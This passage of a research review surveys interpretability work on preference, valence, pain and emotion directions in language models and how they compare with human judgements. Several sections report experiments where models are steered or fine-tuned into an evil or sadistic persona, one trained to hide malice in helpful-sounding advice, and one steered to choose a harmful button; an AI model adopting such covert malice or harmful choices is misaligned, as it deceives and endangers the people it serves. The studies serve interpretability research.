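The valence that guides OLMo's choices also doesn't seem to be specific to OLMo. In another version of the zone experiment, a character called Maya visited the zones, and steering during her visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering during its own. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third character, who had never been to either zone, would choose. The steering apparently marks the zone as good or bad for anyone. A representation that developed for predicting many different characters would plausibly work like this. There is less reason to expect it from a model trained only to track its own rewards.

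### Where the evidence is thin

Each finding about base models rests on few networks. The comparison of preferences between tasks comes from Gemma alone, and the stage-by-stage comparison of choices from OLMo alone. Two of the seven finished models in the zone study, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect, so the connection between valence and choice may not be universal even after post-training, at least at the layers Berg and Kaiser steered. The lack of a robust effect in Gemma is a particular problem because Gemma has the best evidence for a preference vector. Researchers have not yet shown every step of the argument in any one model, from a scale in the base model to a preference that guides the assistant's choice of tasks.

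The zone study's vector also comes from prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the passages, which describe human situations such as shaping dumplings in a warm kitchen or failing to log in for the fourth time. Any model trained on novels will distinguish these moods, so finding the vector in a base model is unsurprising. How the post-trained assistant uses it is more informative. The maze vectors avoid this problem because they come from rewards rather than prose. Other researchers report that base models also have a direction for pain. These findings don't settle whether all these directions are the same as the one that ranks Gemma's tasks.

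A recent base model could have learned an assistant's preferences, including refusals, before its own post-training began. Text collected from the web since late 2022 contains a growing number of chatbot conversations, and developers sometimes add instructions with model answers to the later part of pre-training. If pretrained Gemma learned preferences this way, a probe that predicts the Assistant's choices from it would partly be detecting the effects of earlier chatbots' post-training.

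This problem affects older networks less. The sentiment unit dates from 2017, years before chatbots of this kind existed, and Llama 2's training text was collected when their output was still rare. A general sense of good and bad therefore doesn't depend on assistant-like text. That conclusion doesn't extend to more specific tastes, such as a liking for mathematics or an aversion to legal grey areas. Pretrained Gemma fell furthest behind its post-trained version on these topics.

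## One preference direction or several?

By late 2026, researchers had reported directions for preference, valence, pain, confidence and dozens of emotions, in different models and by different methods. These might all approximate one scale of good and bad, or a model might have many scales that agree in most everyday cases and differ only in unusual ones.

### What "low-dimensional" can mean

The claim that a model's preferences are low-dimensional can mean three things. The first is that one number per option, its utility, is enough to predict the model's choices. This is a claim about behaviour, and researchers can test it by predicting held-out choices. The second is that one direction in the activations carries all the information about the utilities. Researchers can test this by removing the direction and checking whether a new probe still recovers the utilities. The third is that one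 mechanism produces the utilities, so that the same steps in the network evaluate a forged contract and a limerick. This is the hardest claim to test because it requires tracing what the network computes.

Choices that fit a single scale don't imply a single preference direction or a single mechanism. Suppose a network detects harm in one place and tedium in another, and each detector makes the network less likely to choose a task through a separate pathway. If the two effects add, the choices fit a single scale perfectly, even though two directions and two mechanisms produce them. A single direction doesn't imply a single mechanism either, since both detectors could write their results to the same direction.

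Comparing two directions is also difficult because probes at right angles can give identical readings. Suppose two coordinates of the activations are equal on every text in a dataset. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but they give the same reading on each of those texts. Their readings would differ on texts where the two coordinates differ. A low cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things, and a high correlation between their readings doesn't mean they are the same direction.

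### One probe, seven personas

The most direct evidence that personas share a preference direction comes from applying one persona's probe to another. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B six persona prompts and fitted a separate set of utilities under each. The personas were a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character named Damien Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They then used the probe trained on the default Assistant to predict each persona's utilities from Gemma's activations under that persona's prompt.

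If the probe only reproduced the Assistant's ranking, its predictions would match a persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. For Damien Kross, the Assistant's utilities give a baseline correlation of −0.146, while the probe's predictions correlated with his utilities at +0.243. Probes trained on the other personas gave similar results, and the predictions beat the baseline in all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona.

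The sharing is modest, though. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, and the average over all pairings, about 0.44, accounts for 19%. The probes also remained biased towards the persona they were trained on. In pairings that left out the Assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona whose activations it was applied to, and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. The predictions correlated less with the Assistant's utilities (0.38), which counts against the idea that every persona has the Assistant's preferences underneath.

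Some of this bias comes from training each probe on a single persona. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own persona and the least accurate on the others, while the contrarian's was the reverse. The slacker's choices mostly depend on how much effort a task takes, so its probe can probably do well by tracking effort alone, which doesn't help much in predicting other personas' choices. When Gilg and colleagues trained probes on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, the average correlation on a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 to 0.71. So Gemma's personas seem to have more in common than any single-persona probe shows.

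The probes' weight vectors barely resemble each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. The probes could still be reading a shared representation, because different weights can give similar readings, but the evidence for one comes from the predictions and from steering rather than from the weights.

Steering along the Assistant's preference vector raised the chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average across the six personas, and by at least 0.81 for every persona. When the evil persona answered open-ended questions about itself, positive steering raised a judge's average rating of how evil it was from 3.1 to 4.9. The Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength. The vector therefore seems to strengthen whatever the current character favours. It doesn't stand for any particular content, such as cruelty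 or kindness.

### Removing the direction and looking again

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector is the only direction of its kind. They removed it from Gemma's recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction too, and so on. The later probes predicted utilities nearly as well as the original on held-out tasks from familiar topics, but on topics absent from the probes' training, accuracy collapsed after the first removal. Apparently, the later probes had learned which topics the Assistant likes, and only the original had learned something that applies across topics.

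Across 20 persona prompts, the second direction also tracked the personas' utilities almost as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. A third direction did reasonably well on personas with positive tastes (0.50) but poorly when the prompt reversed the Assistant's usual preferences (0.16). Gilg and colleagues conclude that the changes a persona makes to preferences occupy at least two dimensions.

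Removing the preference vector while the model ran barely changed its choices, but removing random directions changed between about 4% and 25% of them. The researchers suggest that removing a random direction can disrupt several directions the model uses. They also acknowledge that removing one dimension out of 5,376 may be too small a change to test whether the preference vector is necessary, in which case the next step would be to remove a larger subspace.

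Research on truth has produced similar results. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes work by Ying and colleagues that found a range of truth directions, some applying across many domains and others to only one, rather than a universal direction. Gemma may represent preference in the same way, with one direction that covers most topics and others that add detail about particular ones.

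### One axis for good and true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue for an axis that covers even more. They asked the assistant model Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its activations just before it answered. Their axis is the first principal component of these activations. At layer 28, it accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's answer. No other component's correlation reached 0.3.

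Steering along this axis also changed whether the model called a news headline positive or negative, and whether it picked "correct" or "incorrect" when offered just the two words, but not whether it picked "apple" or "banana". It changed judgements of fact too. When the researchers steered the model to accept that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, it claimed that *i* comes before *h*. They call the direction the *valence-assent axis* because it covers both what the model rates as good and what it accepts as true.

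To check the overlap, they derived a word-valence axis from judgements of whether words are positive, and a truth axis from judgements of whether one letter precedes another. Readings on the original axis correlated with those on the valence and truth axes at 0.964 and 0.995, but the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.56 and 0.64, equivalent to angles of 56 and 50 degrees. Across all eight models tested, similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 for word valence and from 0.38 to 0.80 for truth. These values are far above chance in spaces with thousands of dimensions, but low enough that the directions are related rather than identical.

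The near-perfect correlations between readings partly reflect the choice of questions. A claim about letter order is either right or wrong, so the activations fall into two groups. Any two directions that separate the groups cleanly will give highly correlated readings. Claims with many degrees of plausibility would be a harder test.

The axis may also represent agreement more than value. Lu and colleagues always recorded activations when the model was about to approve or reject something, so an upcoming "yes" would produce much of the same pattern. In the smallest model (3 billion parameters), the truth axis almost perfectly separated the claims the model accepted from those it rejected, but it was much worse at separating true claims from false ones. This objection applies less to the preference vector in Gemma, because that vector comes from tasks the model read one at a time.

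### An axis for being on the right track

A model can rate an option as good, and it can also estimate how well its own work is going. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for the second kind of estimate in Qwen3-8B. The term "value" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the reward an agent can expect from its current state.

Researchers generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the rule. The researchers then took the player's next paragraph and compared the tokens before and after the rule was satisfied. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the dash satisfies the rule, so they subtracted the average activation over the words before the dash from the average over the words after it. They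 averaged this difference over all the conversations to get the value axis.

The axis carried over to mathematics and programming. Readings were higher when the model said its answer was correct and dropped just before it wrote "Wait" and changed its approach. They were also higher for working code than for the same code with bugs added. Steering towards high value made the model less likely to reconsider, while steering towards low value had the opposite effect. These effects resemble those of the reward and punishment vectors from the maze study, although nobody trained the model on a reward to produce them.

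Training a preference also affected this axis. The researchers used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from any list. The preferred word had the highest reading of the listed options in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would give, and in 36% afterwards. When the trained models had to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, they wrote code with fewer comments, as they do when steered towards high value. So a learned preference for a word seems to make the model more confident about unrelated work.

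But raising an option's reading on this axis in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often, whereas the same kind of intervention with the preference vector in Gemma controls the choice almost completely. The researchers conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is. The model would then represent "this is a good option" and "this is going well" separately, with some influence on each other. However, the two results come from different models, and Gilg and colleagues also failed to steer choices in a Qwen model, so testing this axis in Gemma would give more convincing evidence.

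#### A different direction at different depths

The value axis in Qwen3-8B also changes direction after layer 13, becoming nearly perpendicular to the axis in earlier layers. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey take this as a sign that the estimate of value emerges in the middle of the network. The early direction may only pick up cues in the wording.

Preference probes in Gemma show a more gradual version of this. Probes from early layers are nearly perpendicular to those from late layers, and the direction becomes stable from about layer 26. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a valence component in the emotion vectors of two open models, but its axis was not consistent from layer to layer. So even in the simplest case, a model's "preference direction" is shorthand for a series of directions, one per layer, that may agree only over part of the network.

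### Many emotions, one effect on choice

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguishes anger from grief, which would look much the same on a single evaluative scale. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. In the resulting vectors, similar emotions cluster together, with fear near anxiety and sadness near grief. The main component, which runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, accounts for 26% of the variation among the vectors. A component for intensity accounts for another 15%, and finer distinctions make up the rest.

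The vectors also predict and influence what Claude prefers. The researchers compared Claude's preferences for 64 activities in pairs and scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

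Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that started level with another would be preferred in about 77% of comparisons after steering with "blissful" and 15% after steering with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well the emotion had predicted preference before steering.

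One explanation is that every emotion vector contains some amount of a common valence direction, and that only this part affects the choice. Claude would then have many emotion directions but one preference scale. Alternatively, each emotion could influence choices in its own way, so that hostility and boredom make an activity unattractive through different mechanisms. Subtracting the valence component from each vector and steering with the remainder would help distinguish these explanations. If the remainder had little effect on preferences, a single preference scale would be the better explanation.

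### Pain, fear and the choice of baseline

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tested whether pain has its own direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their pain sentences described physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. The control sentences described fear, anger and disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral facts. The researchers took the difference between each model's average activations on the two sets and removed the main patterns in the control sentences. The resulting direction separated pain from the controls in every model, and worked about as well in base models as in post-trained ones.

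This direction was close to perpendicular to the one for fear (an average cosine of 0.12) and to the one for negative emotion (0.21). Much of this separation follows from how the researchers built the direction, as they point out, so it is weaker evidence against a single bad-to-good scale than it appears. Suppose pain sentences score 3 for badness and 2 for pain, and fear sentences score 3 for badness and 0 for pain. If both directions are measured from a neutral sentence at (0, 0), the pain direction is (3, 2) and the fear direction is (3, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.83. If the pain direction is instead measured from the fear sentences, it becomes (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the fear direction because the subtraction removes the badness that pain and fear share.

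When Tagliabue and colleagues measured all the directions relative to neutral sentences, the cosine between the pain and fear directions rose to 0.58, and the cosine between the pain and negative emotion directions rose to 0.77. So the directions for pain, fear and other negative states share a large component, which could well be general badness, and the pain direction also has a component specific to pain.

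That separate part seems to matter. Activations along the pain direction were higher than in neutral conversations when a user insulted the model or repeatedly rejected its work, and lower when the user was suffering. Readings for fear and negative emotion were instead higher for the user's suffering than for harm aimed at the model. When the researchers rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, the pain reading rose only about half as much, so the wording alone doesn't explain the rise. They accept that the direction may represent the pain of whoever is about to speak, not the model's own.

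Pain and fear vectors also affect choices differently. In one test, Tagliabue and colleagues told steered Qwen 2.5 models to press one of two buttons, one that deleted something harmlessly and one that deleted something harmfully. Under pain steering, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful button 94% of the time. Fear vectors of the same length produced far fewer harmful choices. If both vectors worked only through a shared scale of badness, their effects would probably be more alike. The researchers had fine-tuned these models to stop them from denying that they feel pain, so the released versions might behave differently.

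*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that the pain direction in Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. If the model placed pain and joy on a single scale of good and bad, their cosine should be negative. But the pain direction was again measured against controls that included negative states, while the emotions were measured against neutral sentences. Those controls remove most of the badness from the pain direction, so what it still shares with joy may be strong feeling.

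### The same direction in a different role

Lampinen and colleagues give reasons to doubt the assumption, made in the studies so far, that a direction keeps its meaning from one text to the next. After their factuality direction reversed on "opposite day", they fitted a new one on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it identified the true answer in both. They then had Gemma-3-27B read one conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

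Answers to general science questions stayed in the same positions along the new direction. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, the answers' positions reversed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, these positions switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even when their themes were similar. This suggests that the reversals depend more on the role the model has taken in the conversation than on what it has read.

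Steering along a fixed direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The research covered factuality and ethics, not preferences between tasks, but a preference vector fitted at the start of a conversation could plausibly have the same problem later on.

This evidence doesn't necessarily favour many directions over one. A clean reversal, like the one for harmful tasks under the evil persona, is easier to explain if the model uses the same direction in the new role but places things differently along it. The reversals do rule out a direction that means the same thing, such as "true" or "good", in every context.

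### Do larger models keep personas apart?

Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma's personas may share a preference direction because the model is fairly small and has to compress its preferences, while larger models can keep them separate. On Qwen-3.5-122B, they failed to steer the model's choices and also got a disappointing result when they tried to build an evil persona into its weights instead of describing it in a prompt.

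After fine-tuning on 1,485 examples meant to make it a sadist, Qwen chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. A probe trained on the sadist's activations scored 0.71 at predicting the sadist's utilities, but only +0.05 at predicting the Assistant's. The Assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's utilities. Probes transferred better between prompted personas in Gemma, where scores were typically 0.4 to 0.7.

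These figures may look worse than they are. For prompted personas, Gilg and colleagues compared each probe's predictions with the correlation between the two sets of utilities. The sadist ranks harmful requests near the top and mathematics last, so its utilities probably correlate clearly negatively with the Assistant's. A probe that only reproduced the Assistant's preferences might therefore have scored well below −0.10. Near-zero transfer would still mean that the probe could not predict the sadist's choices, but it would not show that the two characters have nothing in common.

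Fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer either. Other researchers had released versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to be sarcastic, poetic, remorseful and so on. The Assistant's probe beat the baseline for all of these characters when Gilg and colleagues chose the best layer for each. In a version trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the baseline was −0.14 and the probe reached 0.25, almost the same as for the prompted evil persona in Gemma. The probe transferred to fine-tuned characters in a model with 8 billion parameters but not in one with 122 billion, so size remains a possible explanation.

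The two models differ in too many other ways to be sure. They come from different developers, and the sadist's training was more extreme than the sarcasm training. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 10 billion parameters per token, so it is smaller than Gemma by that measure. A lack of space isn't an obvious reason for Gemma to share directions either, since its 5,376 dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular ones.

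Comparisons across sizes within one model family give mixed hints. In the Qwen2.5 models that Lu and colleagues tested, the similarity between the value axis and the truth axis fell from 0.80 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion, then rose to 0.61 at 72 billion. The value axis's similarity to word valence showed no clear trend. Lampinen and colleagues found that conversations changed factuality readings most in the largest Gemma 3 model, somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter model, and very little in the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models therefore seem to adapt more to a role, but they could do this by changing where things fall along a shared direction. Repeating the transfer experiment on several sizes of Gemma 3, with the same personas both prompted and fine-tuned, would address the question more directly.

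### Four axes in Claude's replies

Researchers can also look for simple structure in what a model writes, without examining its activations. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in which users brought Claude a subjective task. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy and harm reduction, appeared in the replies in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together, after controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

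This produced four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor (admitting uncertainty) against execution (delivering a polished result). Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, and Opus 4.7 towards caution and depth. The differences were small, with each model at most about a quarter of a standard deviation from the average. Together the four axes captured 15% of the variation in the 339 labels, which leaves most of it unexplained. Four labels would account for about 1.2% if all of them varied equally and independently.

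None of the four axes runs from good to bad, since both ends of each are qualities that Claude's developers want. This is compatible with a single preference direction. An evaluative scale would help determine which reply Claude gives in a particular conversation, but the labels describe only that reply, not the alternatives Claude rated lower. Similarly, a diner who always orders the dish she most wants might have fish, pasta and soup on different days. Her orders might vary mainly from heavy to light, even though a single ranking decided all of them.

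Axes of behaviour also need not correspond to directions in the activations. A single internal direction for caution could make replies both longer and more critical, and so contribute to two of Anthropic's axes. Conversely, encouragement and humour might depend on separate directions that post-training happened to strengthen together, and so appear as one axis in the text. To link axes to directions, Anthropic would have to steer a model along an internal direction and check whether its replies moved along only one of these axes.

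## How closely do these representations resemble human valuation?

Gemma's Assistant would rather write a comic story than help someone bribe an employee, and so would most people, but this is weak evidence of resemblance because many different rankings would put those two tasks in the same order. "Human-like" could mean that a model gives things the same ratings as people do, that its ratings vary along the same few dimensions, that its choices show the same biases, or that it arrives at its valuations by the same kind of process as a brain. One of these can hold without the others. For example, a model could give the same ratings as people but arrive at them by a different process.

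### The human side

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. People can place "winter" on all of these scales, even those that make little literal sense. Three dimensions accounted for much of the variation in ratings across dozens of scales: *evaluation* (good or bad), *potency* (strong or weak) and *activity* (active or passive). The same three dimensions appeared in many countries.

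Theories of emotion use a similar set of dimensions: valence, *arousal* (from calm to excited) and *dominance* (from submissive to in control). Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, but fear has higher arousal. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) links these dimensions to Osgood's and notes that people have rated thousands of English words on all three. Valence seems to vary least between languages. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fitted directions for valence and arousal separately in each language, then compared them in a shared space. The valence directions largely agreed. The arousal directions diverged more, though the choice of texts and embedding model could explain some of this.

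In 2014, Stauffer and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to juice according to its utility, which they inferred from the animals' choices between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues cite this work as a parallel to their utility probes, but the parallel is loose. Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and the animal learns from that difference. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so whatever the probe detects does not drive this kind of learning.

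### Osgood's dimensions in Gemma

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for Osgood's dimensions in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They examined the table that turns tokens into vectors, which is the same for every prompt.

To find a direction for kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites similar in meaning to that pair, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the ten. A word's rating was the cosine between its vector and this direction. They rated 301 words on 28 scales this way and compared the results with a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people had rated each word on each scale.

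The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relationships between scales matched more closely. For example, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind, so those two scales are correlated. When the researchers computed such a correlation for every pair of scales, the correlations from the 12-billion-parameter model correlated with the human ones at 0.82. This may be partly because errors in the ratings of single words tend to average out over 301 words.

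Principal component analysis then reduced the 28 scales to three components, which kept 40–55% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first component ran from bad to good in all three models, as it did in the survey. The second ran from words like "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy", and it did not match potency. The third roughly matched activity. Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

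The choice of scales partly determines this result. Kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and healthy–sick all have a good end and a bad end, so the largest component will probably be evaluative in any system that represents the words' meanings. This applies equally to the human survey, so it doesn't explain away the match between the model and human results. But it makes the size of the first component weak evidence that a model represents the world mainly in terms of good and bad.

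The overlap between scales also affects what the models write. Moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate winter with kindness. Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. They resemble the halo effect in people, who tend to judge attractive strangers as kinder.

### Nine emotions and one axis

Two studies from 2026 started from emotions instead of opposites. For *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (June 2026), Radwan, Liu and colleagues wrote one short story for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness and neutral. In the anger story, a driver cuts you off in traffic and laughs. A language model paraphrased each story 50 times. The researchers ran the paraphrases through 14 models and averaged each model's last-token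 activations from the second-to-last layer for each category. Each model's nine averages are called *centroids*.

The *valence axis* is the first principal component of the centroids. If c₁ to c₉ are the centroids and c̄ is their mean, it is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σ (v · (cₖ − c̄))²

The researchers used their knowledge of which emotions are pleasant only to choose the axis's sign, so that joy would score positive. The axis accounted for 41–58% of the variation between centroids, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced the meaningful words in the stories with invented ones, the resulting axis no longer separated positive film reviews from negative ones, so the axis depends on what the stories mean.

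To compare the models with people, the researchers used a public dataset in which 123 people watched 28 emotional video clips and rated their valence. Each model read a written description of every clip, and the researchers correlated the descriptions' positions along the axis with the average human ratings. The correlations were between 0.930 and 0.944 for all six sizes of Qwen3, 0.935 for Mistral-7B, and between 0.65 and 0.83 for Llama-4-Scout, two Gemma models and Phi-2. They were much lower for three older small models: 0.28 for Pythia-1.4B, 0.13 for TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.03 for BLOOM-560M.

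A correlation above 0.9 on clips that evoke strong emotions does not necessarily show fine-grained agreement, because such clips are an easy test. In a hypothetical set, half the clips are pleasant and average 7 on a rating scale, half are unpleasant and average 3, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 1. A model that only sorted these clips into the two groups would reach a correlation of 0.89. The axis reached 0.70 on human ratings of single words, many of which are close to neutral.

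The same method failed for arousal in text, where the correlation with human ratings of words was at most 0.18. The correlation was 0.80 for arousal in images, with a network trained on pictures and captions. By this method, language models match people much better on valence than on arousal. The weaker match on arousal may be due to the method, since the emotion vectors in Claude include a component for intensity.

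### Size matters less than training

Within the Qwen3 family, the axes were almost identical, with an average agreement of 0.995 across the 15 pairs of sizes. Models of different sizes have residual streams of different widths, so this figure is presumably based on their readings of the same texts, not on the vectors themselves. Between Qwen3 models and models from other families, average agreement was only 0.585 across 48 pairs. Most of the drop is due to the three models that failed the human comparison, since agreement between Qwen3 and Mistral was 0.939.

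A human-like valence axis evidently doesn't require a very large network. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, matched human ratings at 0.933, while Pythia, with more than twice as many, reached only 0.28. Radwan and colleagues attribute the difference to modern training. This includes more text, better filtering and post-training (which Pythia and BLOOM never had), and the comparison can't separate their effects.

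The older models may still represent good and bad despite this failure. The smallest version of GPT-2 is smaller than any of the three, yet it has a direction for the sentiment of film reviews. In the older models, the largest difference between the nine centroids may be something other than pleasantness.

A follow-up paper, *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, August 2026), tested whether models use the axis. Steering along it changed the sentiment of text written by Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen or Gemma. Qwen3's axis best matches human ratings, so a close match doesn't guarantee that the axis influences what a model writes.

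Radwan also removed the axis from the activations of three models at every layer. This lowered the accuracy of a separate classifier, trained to read sentiment from the intact activations, by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. The classifier clearly relied on the axis, but this doesn't show that the models needed it. In the June study, a classifier retrained after the removal scored 0.907, compared with 0.909 before, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

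### What a match with brain recordings means

While the 123 viewers watched the 28 clips, electroencephalography (EEG) recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Radwan and colleagues averaged each clip's recordings across viewers and summarised them as 160 numbers, one for each of five frequency ranges at each of 32 electrodes. They then used ridge regression to predict each clip's position on a language model's valence axis from these numbers, fitting the regression on the other 27 clips each time. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.80, compared with 0.07 when a random direction replaced the valence axis.

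This shows that both the averaged recordings and the model's axis carry information about how pleasant a clip is. We would expect them to correlate if both respond to the clips' content, whatever mechanism each uses. The same regression predicted the viewers' own ratings at 0.86. The viewers' questionnaire answers therefore match the brain recordings at least as well as Qwen does, even though a list of answers shares no mechanism with a brain.

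The match also covers only part of the scale. At the single electrode and frequency range with the strongest signal, the correlation was 0.48 over all 28 clips, but 0.87 for the nine meant to evoke anger, amusement or tenderness and about zero for the other 19. The signal was strongest towards the back of the head, over the areas that process vision, so it may partly reflect what the clips looked like. The researchers attribute it to visual processing of highly arousing clips and make no claim about where the brain represents valence.

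The resemblance also holds more for the group than for individuals. At the eight channels that worked best for the group, the correlation within individuals averaged −0.06. Choosing the best of the 160 features separately for each person raised the average strength of the correlation to 0.62, but with only 28 clips, the best of 160 unrelated features would reach a little over 0.5 by chance.

In language models, the nine emotions differ most in pleasantness, but the August study found that in EEG recordings they seem to differ most in arousal. When Radwan applied the nine-centroid method to EEG features, joy and fear landed at the same end of the resulting axis, which separated pleasant from unpleasant clips no better than chance. Radwan had to build a new axis from valence labels, which scored 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5. The difference may be a limit of EEG, since scalp electrodes pick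 up only part of the brain's activity.

Radwan further reports that a sentiment classifier trained on text also works on images, sounds and EEG. This shows that each medium has its own usable axis, but not that the media share one. The classifier applies a slope and an intercept to one number, the item's position along the axis for its medium. If the slope is positive, this leaves the order of the items unchanged, and the score depends only on that order. The score for images was therefore 0.961 whether the classifier was trained on text, sounds or EEG.

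### Money now or money later

Comparing biases in choice can reveal more than comparing ratings, because a system that merely calculated well would not have these biases. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now.

Under *exponential* discounting, this amount grows like compound interest, by the same percentage every month. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, it grows like simple interest, by the same number of dollars:

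equivalent amount after n months = $1,000 × (1 + kn)

People tend to discount hyperbolically. With k at 0.1, $1,000 now is worth as much as $2,200 in a year. Someone who discounts this way takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, but prefers $1,500 in five years to $1,000 in four. Under exponential discounting, delaying both payments equally never reverses the choice.

GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. A constant interest rate would have produced the exponential curve. The hyperbolic pattern seems to resemble human discounting, but a crude rule such as "add $100 for each month of waiting" also produces a perfect hyperbola. The experiment always included money now as an option, so it did not test for preference reversals, which are a more distinctive human behaviour. The main analysis also left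 out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

### The price of a life

GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives are much harder to recognise as human, and few people would endorse them. To derive them, Mazeika and colleagues first fitted a curve for each country to the utility of saving N people there:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. A difference of 1.15 between b₁ and b₂ gives a rate of 10 to 1 when a is 0.5, and about 3 to 1 when a is 1. A model that responds only weakly to the number of people saved will therefore have extreme exchange rates, even if it favours one country only slightly.

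The standard prompt doesn't say that choosing one group means letting the other die, so the model may be ranking how welcome each outcome would be rather than deciding whom to save. In the test by Khan and colleagues, the ranking disappeared when GPT-4o could answer "No preference". Moral questions seem especially prone to these effects of wording and answer format. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that biases in how researchers presented the options had confounded earlier comparisons with people, and that models' answers were highly sensitive to the format of the prompt.

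The order in which GPT-4o ranked countries is less strange than its exchange rates between lives. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* follows up the original result, in which GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. Pakistanis, Indians and Brazilians came next, then Chinese and Japanese people, then Europeans. The order runs roughly from poorer countries to richer ones. Many people believe that help should go first to those who have least, and a forced choice with no other information could make that principle appear as an exchange rate between lives.

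Khan and colleagues compared models with people more directly, by prompting models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. The models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as human answers from different countries typically were from each other, or about twice as far with optimised prompts. If the human figures are national averages, this probably exaggerates the gap, because averages differ less than individual answers do. Models also rated some cover letters differently when shown them side by side than when shown them one at a time. People's judgements also shift between these formats, but the researchers did not check whether the models' ratings shifted in the same direction.

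### Does resemblance point to human writing?

Learning from human writing would make a model's valuations resemble people's, but so would post-training on human ratings and example replies. For example, an assistant that ranks fraud near the bottom agrees with most writers and most raters, so its ranking could have come from either. A resemblance is evidence for writing over post-training only if it involves something post-training was unlikely to teach, or if it appears in a model without post-training.

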